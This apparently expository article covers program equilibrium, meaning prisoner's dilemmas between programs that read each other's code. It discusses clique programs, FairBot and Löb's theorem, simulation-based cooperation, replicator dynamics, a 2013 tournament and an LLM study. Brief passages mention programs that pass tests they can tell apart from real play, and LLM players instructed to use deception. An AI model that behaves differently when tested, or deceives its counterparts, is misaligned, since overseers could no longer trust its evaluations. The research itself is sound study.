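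The objection also rests on confusing the programs with the players. The players are Anna and Ben, who own separate disks and choose separately what to submit. Even if they submit identical texts, their results can differ, since a text that uses MY INDEX can give one of them 1 and the other 2.5.

### Binmore's defence of defection

Howard's model draws on Binmore's idea of Gödel numbers on foreheads, but Binmore himself firmly rejects cooperation in the one-shot prisoner's dilemma. In *Why all the fuss?* (2015), he calls the standard analysis trivial and the attempts to refute it fallacious. In *The Origins of Fair Play* (2007), he explains that rational players don't cooperate because the game lacks the conditions that rational cooperation requires. He finds this no more paradoxical than a strong swimmer drowning with both feet in concrete.

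Experiments partly support him. Binmore reports that slightly more than half of subjects cooperate the first time they play, which he attributes to habits from daily life, where people meet repeatedly and can punish those who cheat. In public goods games, which resemble a prisoner's dilemma with many players, two surveys found that about 90 percent of subjects end up contributing nothing.

None of this conflicts with Theorem 1, which is about a game that supplies a missing condition. The clique program also passes a test that Binmore sets for moral arguments. His mother used to ask him what would happen if everybody behaved as he did, and he would silently object that he was not everybody. This objection applies to an argument for cooperating that starts from "if we all reason alike", but not to Anna's reason for keeping the clique program, because she only has to ask what happens if she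 alone changes her text.

### Why full transparency looks contradictory

More fundamentally, Wärneryd argues that no game can let players observe each other's strategies completely, because one can't define the set of strategies for such a game.

In game theory, a strategy is a plan that covers every situation that could arise. If Anna and Ben each see the other's strategy before acting, each strategy must include a response to every strategy the other could have. If both choose from the same set of strategies S, S must contain every function from S to {C, D}, where C is cooperation and D is defection.

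No finite set can do this, since m strategies allow 2ᵐ patterns of response, which is always more than m. An infinite set doesn't solve the problem either, which one can prove with an argument from the mathematician Georg Cantor:

1. Suppose that S contains every function from S to {C, D}.
2. Define a new strategy s′ that responds to each strategy s with the opposite of what s does against its own copy.
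3. Since s′ assigns C or D to every member of S, it should be in S itself.
4. But s′ differs from every s in S in at least one place, namely its response to s. It is therefore not in S, which contradicts step 1.

The three programs from the earlier game show how this works. Each row gives a program's action against the program named at the top of the column:

| | Against "always cooperate" | Against "always defect" | Against the clique program |
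|---|---|---|---|
| **Always cooperate** | C | C | C |
| **Always defect** | D | D | D |
| **Clique program** | D | D | C |
| **New strategy s′** | D | C | D |

The diagonal shows what each of the three programs plays against its own copy: C, D, C. The new strategy reverses these to D, C, D, so it differs from "always cooperate" in the first column, from "always defect" in the second and from the clique program in the third.

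Tennenholtz's model avoids the contradiction because players submit texts, and most possible patterns of responses have no text that computes them. One can list all finite texts, shorter ones first, and Cantor's argument then produces a pattern that no text on the list computes.

A programmer could still try to write s′ as a program that runs the other program on that program's own text, then does the opposite. This works against any program that halts on its own text. But against its own copy, the program would run itself without end and never choose an action, so it can be written in a general-purpose language but not in one that guarantees every program halts.

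Wärneryd acknowledges that restricting strategies to programs avoids the contradiction, but he still thinks the informal argument for conditional cooperation is misleading because it leaves the players' other strategies unspecified. This is a fair criticism of Gauthier's two-disposition game, but not of Tennenholtz's model, whose grammar specifies the available programs. The grammar leaves out some patterns of response, but this doesn't weaken Theorem 1, since its proof also works in richer languages.

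Wärneryd's own solution allows every possible response but restricts what players see. He sorts the strategies into classes and lets each player observe only the class of the other's strategy. With two classes, there are four strategies, since a player can cooperate or defect in response to each class. Suppose the strategy "cooperate with class 1, defect against class 2" is alone in class 1 and the other three are in class 2. Two players who use the first strategy cooperate. If one of them switches, that player's new strategy is in class 2, so the other defects. Players can sustain cooperation here by observing one yes-or-no fact about each other, without seeing a whole program.

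### When players can deviate without being noticed

Some facts about an opponent are less useful. Suppose Anna's program receives only the length of Ben's text. Whatever length makes her program cooperate, Ben can submit a text of that length that defects. For instance, DO(1,0) and DO(0,1) both have seven characters, and he can lengthen either with extra semicolons.

Duclaux and colleagues turn this observation into a theorem. In their model, each program receives a signal about the opponent's program instead of reading its text. Formally, the signal is a belief that assigns a probability to each program the opponent might have submitted. Programs that produce the same signal are indistinguishable to the opponent.

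They say that a player has undetectable deviations if the following holds for every program π the player might submit, every signal μ that program might receive, and every action x. There must be another program ρ, or π itself, that

- produces the same signal for the opponent as π does, and
- takes action x when it receives μ.

By their Theorem 2.11, if both players have undetectable deviations, the outcomes of program equilibria are exactly the pure Nash equilibria of the base game, meaning those in which nobody randomises. In the prisoner's dilemma, this leaves only mutual defection.

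Suppose that, in an equilibrium of the program game, Anna could do better in the base game by switching to action x while Ben's action stayed the same. By assumption, she has a program ρ that takes action x and gives Ben's program the same signal as her current one. If she submits ρ, Ben's program acts as before, so she gains. That contradicts equilibrium, so her original action must be a best reply to Ben's. The same reasoning applies to Ben, so their actions form a Nash equilibrium of the base game. Conversely, players can reproduce any pure equilibrium of the base game by submitting programs that always take the equilibrium actions.

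The dominance argument works again because Anna can change her action while Ben's stays fixed. The theorem also covers the worst case of the guarantor problem, in which both players can show one text and run any other. They can then change their actions without changing what the opponent sees, so only mutual defection remains.

Cooperation fails even if only one player can deviate undetectably. Duclaux and colleagues prove that such a player always plays a best reply to the other's action in equilibrium. If only Anna can do this, she therefore defects. Ben defects too, because cooperating against her would get him 0, while always defecting guarantees him at least 1.

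Undetectable deviations are possible only if each group of programs that produce the same signal includes at least one program for every action. With two actions, each group must therefore contain at least two programs. This means the number of different signals times the number of actions can't exceed the number of programs. When players see the full text, each program is in a group of its own and the condition fails, which is why Theorem 2.11 doesn't contradict Theorem 1.

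Ruling out undetectable deviations doesn't guarantee cooperation, however. If "always cooperate" and "always defect" were the only programs, each player could see which one the other had submitted, but neither program would use that information, so mutual defection would remain the only equilibrium. Cooperation requires both a signal that reveals the deviation and a program that responds to it.

Testing a program's behaviour reveals less than reading its text. If Anna's program receives only the results of running Ben's on a set of test inputs, Ben can submit a program that behaves well on those inputs and defects on all others. Duclaux and colleagues conclude that tests can deter him only if his program can't distinguish them from the real game.

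The theorem doesn't settle the many cases between no information and the full text. More transparency makes deviations easier to notice, but it also changes every program's input, and so possibly what every program does. Duclaux and colleagues therefore leave open whether players can always sustain the same outcomes when they learn more about each other.

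## What happens when the two texts differ, and can the test be loosened?

Two clique programs defect against each other if their texts differ by a single character, even when that character doesn't affect what either program does.

### Small differences that end cooperation

Adding a few spaces to one line of Howard's BASIC program, and to the matching DATA line, produces a variant. The variant recognises its own copies as reliably as the original does, but neither program recognises the other. Howard expected a population of such programs to split into types that cooperate only among themselves, though the differences between them are minute, and he remarked that this is "scarcely unknown in the real world".

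Critch gives the example of a changed comment, a note to human readers that the computer skips. He adds that a program in the language C++ and one in Python will always defect against each other. In the interview with Filan, Oesterheld imagines two players who write the same rule in a different order. In the 2004 language, their programs would look like this:

```
Anna:  IF P1 = P2 THEN DO(1,0); ELSE DO(0,1);
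Ben:   IF P1 ≠ P2 THEN DO(0,1); ELSE DO(1,0);
```

The two texts express the same rule, but they don't match, so both programs defect and each player gets 1.

### A problem of coordination

Two mismatched variants are not an equilibrium, because either player could raise both payoffs from 1 to 2 by submitting the other's text. If both did so at once, they would swap texts and still not match. Theorem 1 therefore still holds, but the players have to agree on one text before submitting, and the theorem doesn't determine which one.

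A short calculation, which is not in Howard's paper or Critch's, shows how much this can cost. Suppose there are m variants, each of which cooperates only with its exact copy, and both players pick one at random with equal probabilities. They match with probability 1/m, so each expects

R/m + P(1 − 1/m) = P + (R − P)/m.

With the usual payoffs, the expected payoff is 1.5 for two variants and 1.1 for ten. These random choices are an equilibrium, because every variant earns Anna the same amount and no other program earns her more. Adding another space always makes a new variant, so the number of variants, m, has no upper limit, and the expected payoff can get arbitrarily close to 1.

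If Ben submits a particular variant with probability r, Anna expects a payoff of 1 + r from submitting it too, so she should choose the variant he is most likely to use. Both players therefore do better if one variant is the obvious choice, as a well-known published version would be.

They could also agree on a text beforehand, as Oesterheld suggests in the interview. In the base game, Anna gains by breaking a promise to cooperate. But if she promises to submit a certain program and expects Ben to submit it too, keeping the promise is her best reply. Agreement is harder when people write their programs separately, perhaps years apart, and when the programs do much more than play one game. With such cases in mind, Oesterheld called Tennenholtz's equilibrium "fragile and unlikely to be realized in practice" in *Robust program equilibrium* (2018).

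### Ignoring differences that don't matter

The simplest way to loosen the test is to delete comments and extra spaces from both texts before comparing them. Programs in the 2004 language can't edit text, so the computer would have to do this as part of the game's rules.

The rules must delete only what never affects a program's behaviour. In Python, for example, the spaces at the start of a line show whether it belongs to a branch. Suppose that Anna's program contains these lines and then plays the action it has stored:

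```
action = "C"
if mine != theirs:
    match = False
    action = "D"
```

Ben submits the same text with the last line moved to the left margin, so his program always defects. If the comparison ignores all spaces, the texts still match, so Anna's program cooperates and Ben gets 3.

Deleting spaces also doesn't help when one player writes the test with "=" and the other with "≠". A further rule could convert one form into the other, but every kind of harmless difference would need its own rule.

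Barasz and colleagues consider giving a program a list of texts to cooperate with. For two programs to cooperate, each must list the other. Suppose Anna's program cooperates with its own copies and with Ben's clique program. Its text differs from his, so his program defects and she gets 0. They call the approach inelegant because the programmers have to work out in advance which programs deserve cooperation.

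Two programs can't store each other's full texts, since each would have to be longer than the other, but they can rebuild those texts by quining. Howard describes two programs that recognise each other but not their own copies. He doesn't give their code, but one can write them by adapting the Python line from earlier. Both programs store the same template, with a gap for a letter, which is P in one program and Q in the other. Each program fills the gap with the other's letter and compares the result with its opponent's text.

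If Anna submits P and Ben submits Q, both cooperate, and neither can gain by switching. If both submit P, both defect. The players therefore still have to coordinate on who submits which. A program that builds both texts and accepts either would solve this problem for P and Q, but not for a third program.

If the programs compare only the subroutines that play the prisoner's dilemma, as Howard suggested, Ben could include Anna's subroutine, never use it, and defect. The computer could prevent this by running only a marked section of each text. That section would then effectively be the submitted program, and an extra space inside it would still prevent a match.

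### Cooperating with kin

Nakayama, in *Mutual Cooperation and Unilateral Altruism in a One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma*, defines a wider set of cooperating programs. A program's descendants are the programs made by adding redundant instructions that don't change what it computes. With two kinds of redundant instruction, a program has 2ⁿ descendants with n additions, or 1,024 with ten. Two programs are kin if they share an ancestor, and every program counts as its own ancestor.

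A program can check for a common ancestor in finite time. Every program has a number, and an ancestor's number is never higher than its descendant's, so the search can stop at the smaller of the two programs' numbers. Kleene's theorem then gives a program that cooperates with all its kin and with no other program. Since kin compute the same function, all members of the family cooperate with one another. Anna and Ben can submit any two of them and get 2 each.

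But the family defects against every outsider, even one that computes the same function and so cooperates with every member of the family. Players who want to cooperate still have to agree on an ancestor, though this is easier than agreeing on every character of the program.

### Why no program can test for the same behaviour in general

Ideally, a program would cooperate with any other that behaves as it does. Van der Hoek and colleagues write such a program by replacing the two texts in the clique program's condition with their meanings. They then point out that semantic equivalence is undecidable, which means that no procedure gives the right answer for every pair of programs. One can prove this from the fact that no procedure can tell for every computation whether it ever finishes:

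1. Suppose that a checker could always tell whether two programs take the same action against every opponent.
2. Take any computation M. Let program A always defect. Let program B count the characters in the opponent's text and run M for that many steps. B cooperates if M has finished by then and defects otherwise.
3. If M never finishes, B always defects, just like A. If M finishes after n steps, B cooperates with every opponent whose text has at least n characters, so A and B are not equivalent.
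4. The checker could therefore tell whether M ever finishes, which is impossible in general.

Programs A and B always halt, so the problem remains even if the rules exclude programs that run forever. Rice's theorem extends the problem to any property of the function a program computes, provided some programs have the property and others don't. Nakayama uses the theorem to show that no program can recognise the members of every kin group.

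A simple enough language avoids the problem. In the 2004 language, one can work out what each program does when the texts match and when they differ, and compare the results.

Even a perfect equivalence checker might not get two variants to cooperate. Filan points out that "if equal to me, cooperate, else defect" and its reordered version behave differently, because each cooperates only with its own copy. Whether they are equivalent depends on what counts as a program's input. If a program is a function of both players' texts, as van der Hoek and colleagues define it, Anna's "=" and Ben's "≠" versions are the same function. If it is a function of the opponent's text alone, they differ, because Anna's version cooperates only with her text and Ben's only with his.

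### Conditions on what the other program does

Anna only needs to know that Ben's program will cooperate with hers, not whether the two programs are equivalent. Van der Hoek and colleagues base a program on this condition, using model checking, a method for automatically verifying that a system has some property. Their programs are decision trees in which each branch has a condition about what the players do.

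They call an outcome coherent if every action in it satisfies the condition for taking that action. Depending on the programs, there can be one coherent outcome, several or none:

| Anna cooperates if | Ben cooperates if | Coherent outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| (always) | Anna cooperates | both cooperate |
| Ben cooperates | Anna cooperates | both cooperate, or both defect |
| Ben cooperates | Anna defects | none |

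The wording no longer matters, since Ben can write "unless Anna defects" instead of "if Anna cooperates" without changing the coherent outcomes. A player who cooperates only if the other cooperates is also never the only one cooperating in a coherent outcome. But the second row has the same ambiguity as two players who both follow the rule "do what the other does", where both cooperating and both defecting are coherent.

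Van der Hoek and colleagues reply that a game can also have several Nash equilibria, or none, and that this doesn't make Nash equilibrium an unsuitable concept. The comparison is limited, because the computer has to produce a definite pair of actions before anyone can get a payoff. Barasz and colleagues similarly object that the approach doesn't correspond to an algorithm. Van der Hoek and colleagues identify a condition that guarantees exactly one coherent outcome. In general, though, deciding whether a coherent outcome exists is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

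### Searching for a proof

Barasz and colleagues study a program called FairBot, which cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. It looks for proofs in Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the natural numbers that can also express statements about what a program does. As long as these axioms prove only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

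If Anna and Ben submit two differently written versions of FairBot, both programs cooperate, as Vladimir Slepnev first showed in an unpublished draft. One might expect both searches to fail and both programs to defect, because each seems to be waiting for the other. Critch says that all of the dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists he had seen asked about this were wrong at first.

Löb's theorem explains this. Here □p means "p has a proof in Peano arithmetic". By the theorem, if Peano arithmetic proves □p → p ("if p has a proof, then p is true"), it also proves p. Let A be the statement that Anna's program cooperates with Ben's, and B the statement that Ben's cooperates with hers.

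1. Ben's program cooperates if A has a proof, so □A → B. In the same way, □B → A. Both follow from the programs' definitions, so Peano arithmetic proves them.
2. If "A and B" has a proof, then so do A and B separately. By step 1, both are then true. Peano arithmetic therefore proves □(A and B) → (A and B).
3. By Löb's theorem, Peano arithmetic proves "A and B".
4. Both programs find the proof they are looking for, and both cooperate.

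The proof of the theorem uses the diagonal lemma, which provides a sentence ψ equivalent to □ψ → p. If ψ has a proof, Peano arithmetic proves □ψ → p. It also proves □ψ, because it can verify the proof of ψ, so it proves p. Peano arithmetic can carry out this reasoning too, so it proves □ψ → □p. It proves □p → p by assumption, so it also proves □ψ → p. This is equivalent to ψ, so ψ has a proof, and therefore p does too.

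FairBot cooperates with versions of itself that have different spaces or comments, and even with versions in other programming languages. The two versions can also use different axioms, as long as they share enough axioms for the argument to work.

The outcome depends on which action requires a proof. A program that defects if it can prove its opponent will defect, and otherwise cooperates, defects against its own copy. Duclaux and colleagues showed that when this program meets FairBot, and both search for proofs up to the same length, it cooperates and FairBot defects. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout turns each program into the other and, in a proof system that treats the two actions alike, turns every proof into another of the same length. The two programs must therefore take opposite actions, and FairBot must be the one that defects because it never cooperates with a defector.

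### What proof search costs

No program can search through infinitely many proofs, so a working FairBot has to stop at some length, k characters. Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. It implies that two such programs cooperate if their limits are large enough, even if the limits differ. Duclaux and colleagues have since used Lean 4, a language for computer-checked proofs, to verify the result for two copies. *Math for AI safety* (2026) also describes an automated pipeline that writes such proofs for pairs of programs.

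Trying every possible text would take far too long, since 50 symbols can form about 10¹⁷⁰ texts of 100 characters. A good search would skip most of them, but some programs are also hard to prove anything about. Cooper and colleagues give large neural networks as an example.

A variant by Critch, Dennis and Russell makes the search easier by looking for a proof that if it cooperates, its opponent will too. When the program plays its own copy, the two halves of this statement are equivalent, so the proof is immediate and doesn't need Löb's theorem. Oesterheld explains in the interview that an extra space in one of the programs makes the proof only slightly longer.

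FairBot also cooperates with "always cooperate", which earns Anna 2 when she could have had 3. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can also prove that its opponent defects against "always defect". PrudentBot cooperates with its own copy and with FairBot but defects against "always cooperate".

For the second proof, PrudentBot needs the consistency of Peano arithmetic as an extra axiom. FairBot defects against "always defect" because it finds no proof that this opponent will cooperate. If Peano arithmetic were inconsistent, it would prove everything, including that this opponent will cooperate. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, Peano arithmetic can't prove its own consistency, so PrudentBot has to assume it.

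### Simulations that end by chance

*Robust program equilibrium* proposes a program that runs its opponent instead of searching for proofs. With a small probability ε, the program cooperates at once. Otherwise it runs the opponent's program with its own text as input and copies the result. Oesterheld compares this to tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move.

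If Anna and Ben both submit this program, hers usually simulates his, which usually simulates hers, and so on. But each run has probability ε of cooperating without starting another simulation, so the chain eventually ends. Each earlier run then copies the cooperation of the run it simulated, until both players' programs cooperate. The average number of simulations is (1 − ε)/ε, which is 9 if ε is 0.1 and 99 if ε is 0.01.

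Could Ben gain by submitting something else? His program receives the same input, Anna's text, whether it is choosing his real action or running inside her simulation. It can't tell the two apart, so it cooperates with the same probability q in both. Anna's program then cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)q. As before, her cooperation adds 2 to Ben's payoff and his own costs him 1, so he expects

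1 + 2(ε + (1 − ε)q) − q = 1 + 2ε + (1 − 2ε)q.

If ε is less than one half, this increases with q, so Ben does best by always cooperating, which gives him 2. If ε is one half, he gets 2 whatever he does. If ε is larger, he gains by defecting. In his 2022 note on compatible programs, Oesterheld gives a limit of two thirds because his payoffs are 4, 3, 1 and 0. Both limits equal (R − P)/(T − P), which is also the limit for a clique program that sometimes cooperates on a mismatch.

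The program responds only to what its opponent does, so spaces and comments in the opponent's text don't matter. It also works against programs that are too complicated to prove anything about, as long as it can run them. But it can be exploited. Against "always defect", it still cooperates with probability ε, so its player's expected payoff is only 1 − ε. Making ε smaller reduces this loss but requires more simulations.

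Players who use these methods don't all have to choose the same one. The 2022 note shows that Oesterheld's program cooperates with FairBot. Oesterheld's program either cooperates at once or copies FairBot's move, so it cooperates if FairBot does. FairBot cooperates if it can prove that Oesterheld's program will. So if there is a proof that Oesterheld's program cooperates, it does cooperate, and by Löb's theorem such a proof exists.

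The note extends this to the variant by Critch, Dennis and Russell and to a slightly modified PrudentBot. Any two of the four programs cooperate and form an equilibrium if ε is small enough. The clique program doesn't cooperate with any of them.

### Cooperating below a threshold

*Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* replaces the yes-or-no test for a match with a measure of difference. In its simplest example, each player submits a threshold and cooperates if the measured difference is at most that threshold. The measured difference is the distance between the two thresholds plus random noise, drawn separately and uniformly between 0 and 1 for each player.

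Suppose Anna's threshold is ½ and Ben's is ¾, so the distance is ¼. Anna cooperates if her noise is at most ¼, and Ben if his is at most ½. They therefore cooperate with probabilities ¼ and ½.

If both submit 1, the measured difference never exceeds 1, and both always cooperate. If Ben lowers his threshold by x, where x is at most ½, the distance also grows by x, so he cooperates with probability 1 − 2x and Anna with probability 1 − x. He gains 2x by cooperating less often and loses 2x because Anna does too. His payoff is still 2, so both submitting 1 is an equilibrium, but not a strict one. The paper shows that it becomes strict if each player's cooperation is worth more than 2 to the other.

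Small mismatches reduce payoffs less here than with clique programs. If Ben submits 0.9 and Anna submits 1, he gets 2 and she gets 1.7, while two mismatched clique programs would get 1 each. But the only equilibria with any cooperation have equal thresholds, so the players still have to settle on the same number.

Someone, such as a mediator, also has to provide a measure of difference that both players can trust. The measure has to reflect how the players decide in this game, or Ben could deviate without being detected.

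### Payoffs that simulation can't reach

By Theorem 2, programs that compare texts can sustain a wide range of payoffs with any number of players. Simulation is harder with three players because, if each program simulates both of the others with probability 1 − ε, every simulation can start two more. Cooper and colleagues show that if ε is 0.1, the chance that the simulations ever end is at most one in nine.

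They solve this by having each program first draw a random round number, as if it were in the middle of a repeated game. The program then simulates all the programs only in earlier rounds, so the simulations must end. If the programs share a source of random numbers, they can sustain any achievable payoffs that give every player more than the threat point, including payoffs that require a shared coin toss. Without a shared source, they can't always do so.

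Cooper and colleagues show this with three pirates who have 30 gold pieces. If all three cooperate, each gets 10. A pirate can defect by trying to take more than a fair share. The first two defectors in numerical order get 14 each, and everyone else gets nothing. A pirate can also hire a lawyer. If two pirates do so, all three get 9 whatever the third does, but one lawyer can't stop a defector.

Two pirates can limit the third to 9 by hiring lawyers, so Theorem 2 covers the outcome in which each gets 10. If the programs compare texts, anyone who submits a different text is certain to face two lawyers. If the programs instead use simulation with separate random numbers, the other pirates' programs can fail to detect a deviation.

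Suppose that pirate 1's program uses its random numbers to defect with probability ¾, in such a way that any one simulating program sees it either always defect or always cooperate. The other two programs then each detect defection with probability at most ¾, independently of each other. Both hire lawyers with probability at most 9/16, and pirate 1 gets 9 when they do. Otherwise she gets 14 if she defects and 10 if she doesn't, or 13 on average. She therefore expects at least

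(9/16)·9 + (7/16)·13 = 10.75,

which is more than 10. The others could punish her by defecting instead, but she would still expect about 10.66.

This example concerns one design, but Cooper and colleagues prove that mutual cooperation among the pirates is impossible for any programs that use the others' texts only by running them. (The proof requires separate random numbers and excludes programs that punish others by refusing to halt.) Such a program can notice a deviation only from a later round than the one in which it happens:

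1. Let t be the latest round that pirate 1's program reaches with probability at least ¾, and suppose it defects from round t on.
2. To deter this, pirate 2's program must reach round t + 1 with probability at least ¾.
3. Pirate 2's program could then defect from round t + 1 on. To deter that, pirate 1's program must reach round t + 2 with probability at least ¾.
4. This contradicts the choice of t as the latest such round.

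The prisoner's dilemma with the usual payoffs doesn't have this problem, because each player's action adds a fixed amount to each payoff, whatever the other player does. For games of this kind, Cooper and colleagues show that simulation works without shared random numbers, as long as everyone gets more than the threat point. We don't yet know exactly which payoffs simulation can sustain in other games.

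### What exact matching still does better

The table shows Anna's payoff when she uses each of four programs against different opponents, with the usual numbers. These payoffs hold if FairBot and PrudentBot search long enough to find the proofs they need.

| Anna's program | Its exact copy | Its copy with an extra space | Always defect | Always cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clique program | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
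| FairBot | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| PrudentBot | 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Oesterheld's program | 2 | 2 | 1 − ε | 2 |

The clique program does worse only when the texts differ slightly. PrudentBot equals or beats it in every column, but it needs two proof searches, while the clique program needs only one comparison of texts.

The clique program also always halts, no matter what program Ben submits. Simulating Ben's program can take a long time if it is slow, and may never end if it doesn't halt. A proof search with a fixed limit always ends, but if the limit is too low, two FairBots defect against each other.

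Exact matching is also easier to verify. Anna can see that it sustains cooperation using only the payoff table and the fact that any other text makes her program defect. With FairBot, she has to rely on Löb's theorem, a proof system that proves only true statements, and a search limit high enough for the programs she expects to meet.

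## How do such programs fare in tournaments and evolving populations?

In Howard's imagined tournament, five clique programs, which he called MIRROR, scored 13 each and five defectors scored 9 each. With n MIRROR programs and m defectors, each MIRROR scores m + 2(n − 1) and each defector scores m + n − 1, so MIRROR leads by n − 1 points however many defectors there are. A single MIRROR among nine defectors scores 9, the same as each defector, because it has no copy to cooperate with.

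Howard also claimed that if everyone used MIRROR, a small group of other programs would do badly and die off after a few generations. Checking this requires specifying how scores affect the next generation.

### How the shares change

Biologists and game theorists often use replicator dynamics, in which a program's share of the population grows if its payoff is above average and shrinks if it is below. With separate generations, a program's next share is its current share times its payoff, divided by the average payoff. The following calculation, which is not in Howard's article, applies this rule to the clique program.

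Suppose programs meet at random in a large population. A share c always cooperates, some always defect, and the rest are variants of the clique program, each of which cooperates only with its exact copies. As in the game with three programs, "always defect" earns 1 + 2c and a variant with share x earns 1 + 2c + x, while "always cooperate" earns 2c.

With general payoffs, a variant that makes up a share x of the population earns (R − P)x more than "always defect". It earns (R − P)(x − y) more than another variant with share y, so the more common variant grows faster. "Always cooperate" earns the least and soon disappears.

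Here is one example, in percent of the population:

| Generation | Always cooperate | Always defect | Variant 1 | Variant 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 40 | 20 | 10 |
| 1 | 13 | 47 | 27 | 13 |
| 3 | 0 | 45 | 40 | 15 |
| 6 | 0 | 23 | 66 | 11 |
| 10 | 0 | 3 | 95 | 2 |

The defectors gain at first by exploiting the programs that always cooperate. Variant 2 also grows for a while but then loses to variant 1, even though the two programs may differ by only a single space.

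A variant that starts out more common than each of the others always takes over in the end. The average payoff is 1 + c plus the sum of the squares of the variants' shares. That sum can't exceed the largest share, so the leading variant never earns less than the average and its share never falls. Several equally common variants could stay in balance, but any small lead would grow.

### Why a rare newcomer struggles

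A variant that makes up 1 percent of a population of defectors earns 1.01, while the defectors earn 1. It needs more than a hundred generations to reach half of the population, but only twelve if it starts from 10 percent. A single copy has no advantage and survives only by luck until there is a second one. If copies met each other more often than by chance, even a rare variant would have a clear advantage from the start.

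Defectors who enter a population of clique programs disappear much faster, as Howard expected. They earn 1 while the residents earn almost 2, so their share roughly halves each generation. A group that starts at 10 percent falls below 1 percent in four generations.

A rare new variant does hardly better than a defector in a population dominated by an established one. If its share is y, it earns 1 + y and the established variant earns 2 − y, so it grows only if it already makes up more than half of the population. Making it cooperate with the established variant as well doesn't help, because the established variant still defects against it, giving it 0 instead of 1.

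Howard described a population in which different types of slow program defect against each other but all cooperate with a fast program. The fast program runs on a fast computer and can always work out what a slow program will do. It plays the same move it predicts, so a slow program does best to cooperate with it. Each slow program stores the fast program's listing, and cooperates with that program and with its own copies. Copies of the fast program also recognise each other, so they get 2 against everyone, while slow programs get only 1 when they meet a different slow type. Somebody has to publish the fast program before the others can store its listing.

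### Evolutionary stability

Nakayama uses a standard test of whether a population can resist newcomers. A program X is evolutionarily stable if two copies of X are an equilibrium and if X does better than Y against Y whenever another program Y does as well against X as X itself does.

Nakayama applies the test for evolutionary stability to the same three programs as before, with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0. "Always defect" fails because the clique program gets 1 against it, as much as "always defect" gets against itself, and the clique program gets 3 against its own copy, while "always defect" gets only 1 against the clique program. The clique program passes because its equilibrium is strict, so no other program does as well against it as its own copy does. It is the only evolutionarily stable program of the three, and Nakayama concludes that mutual cooperation will prevail.

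Evolutionary stability alone doesn't establish his claim, because it only means that a population can resist small groups of newcomers. The replicator calculation supports the claim for these three programs if some clique programs are present at the start. When more variants are included, each variant is evolutionarily stable, and the starting shares determine which one wins.

Nakayama extends the result to families of kin, whose members all cooperate with one another. An outsider gets at most 1 against any member, so no outsider can spread from small numbers. In the replicator calculation, a whole family counts as one variant, and its advantage over the defectors is (R − P) times its members' combined share. Ten rare versions of a program could therefore support one another if they were kin, unlike ten rare clique variants.

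A self-sacrificing program, such as Ben's Python program with a space added only outside the quotation, cooperates with a family of programs that defects against it. It does even worse than "always defect", because it gets 0 from the family instead of 1 and the same from every other program. Nakayama expects it to die out.

### The 2013 tournament

In 2013, Alex Mennen ran a one-shot tournament with visible source code on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and artificial intelligence. Entrants wrote functions in Scheme, a dialect of the programming language Lisp. Each function received its opponent's source code and had ten seconds to return C or D. The payoffs were again 3, 2, 1 and 0, and the prize for the highest total was half a bitcoin.

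Under the rules, each person could enter only one program, nobody could copy another entrant's code, and no program played against itself. A clique program would therefore have defected in every match unless two people happened to write the same text.

Before the deadline, participants discussed ways around this, such as comparing only the first 117 characters or looking for an agreed number in the opponent's code, though anyone could include the number and defect. According to the discussion under *Prisoner's dilemma tournament results* (2013), at least one program tried to recognise itself. Its writer jokingly asked future entrants to put the word "LightninRoy" in their code. Another entrant had expected clique programs "from optimists". One reader posted a plan that began with an exact comparison of the two programs, but never entered it.

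There were 21 entries, so each program played 20 matches. The top three ignored the opponent's code and chose at random. A reader later ran the whole tournament another hundred times, and the order changed:

| Entry | What it did | Score | Average of 100 reruns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margaret Sy | defected at random, 80% of the time | 39 | 34.95 |
| rpglover64 | tossed a fair coin | 38 | 32.03 |
| THE BLACK KNIGHT | tossed a fair coin | 36 | 32.48 |
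| selbram | defected against everyone in the original run | 34 | 36.15 |
| Quinn | defected against all but three programs | 33 | 37.08 |
| Three separate entries | always cooperated | 24, 26 and 28 | about 26.1 each |

The three programs that always cooperated behaved identically but finished up to four points apart, so luck accounts for much of the original ranking. The two best programs in the reruns had defected against almost everyone. If all 21 programs had cooperated, each would have scored 40, more than the winner did.

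Random programs did well partly because many opponents relied on simulation. An opponent might run a random program, see it cooperate, and cooperate in return, but the program could then defect when it ran again for the actual move. Comparing texts avoids this problem because a program's text doesn't change between runs.

The prize also gave entrants a reason to lower other people's scores. Quinn's program waited nine seconds before defecting, so that an opponent simulating it might run out of time and get 0 instead of 1. A player who cares only about their own payoff, as Tennenholtz assumes, gains nothing from this delay. The tournament mostly measured how well people guessed what other entrants would write in an unfamiliar language, and didn't test whether clique programs can sustain cooperation.

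### Programs written by language models

In the main experiments of *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, the language model Kimi-K2 wrote programs for two games. One was a ten-round prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. The other was the Coin Game, in which two players move around a grid and collect red and blue coins. A player gets 1 point for any coin, but if the coin is the opponent's colour, the opponent loses 2 points.

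Each experiment had ten stages. At every stage, the model described a strategy for each player and then wrote it as a Python program, after seeing the opponent's previous program and all earlier results. The new program received its own text and the opponent's current text as input. The researchers gave the players one of three goals: to maximise their score, to do so cooperatively, or to do so with deception where it helped.

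The researchers found that the opponent's text influenced each program's decisions most at the first stage, and that this influence then dropped sharply. In the prisoner's dilemma, the programs became simpler and relied on the opponent's past moves, much like tit for tat. The paper reports no clique programs among them.

The drop may have occurred because programs in a repeated game can respond to past moves, so they have less need to inspect each other's text. Inability to read code is probably not the reason. In a separate test, Kimi-K2 read 239 strategies and predicted whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a player that always cooperates. It was right about 80 percent of the time when it answered directly and 87 percent when it reasoned first.

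The researchers also applied replicator dynamics to the three goals. In the prisoner's dilemma, a population of cooperative players and a population of deceptive players were both stable. In the Coin Game, players who simply maximised their score took over from every starting point.

One appendix describes exact comparison as "characteristically fragile" and tests a looser version of the clique program with another model, DeepSeek-V3. In each of ten runs, two players independently wrote programs meant to recognize similar programs, using tools such as keyword searches, and cooperate with them. The programs then played 20 rounds. They cooperated in 85.5 percent of all moves, and in 305 of the 306 moves that followed a round of mutual cooperation.

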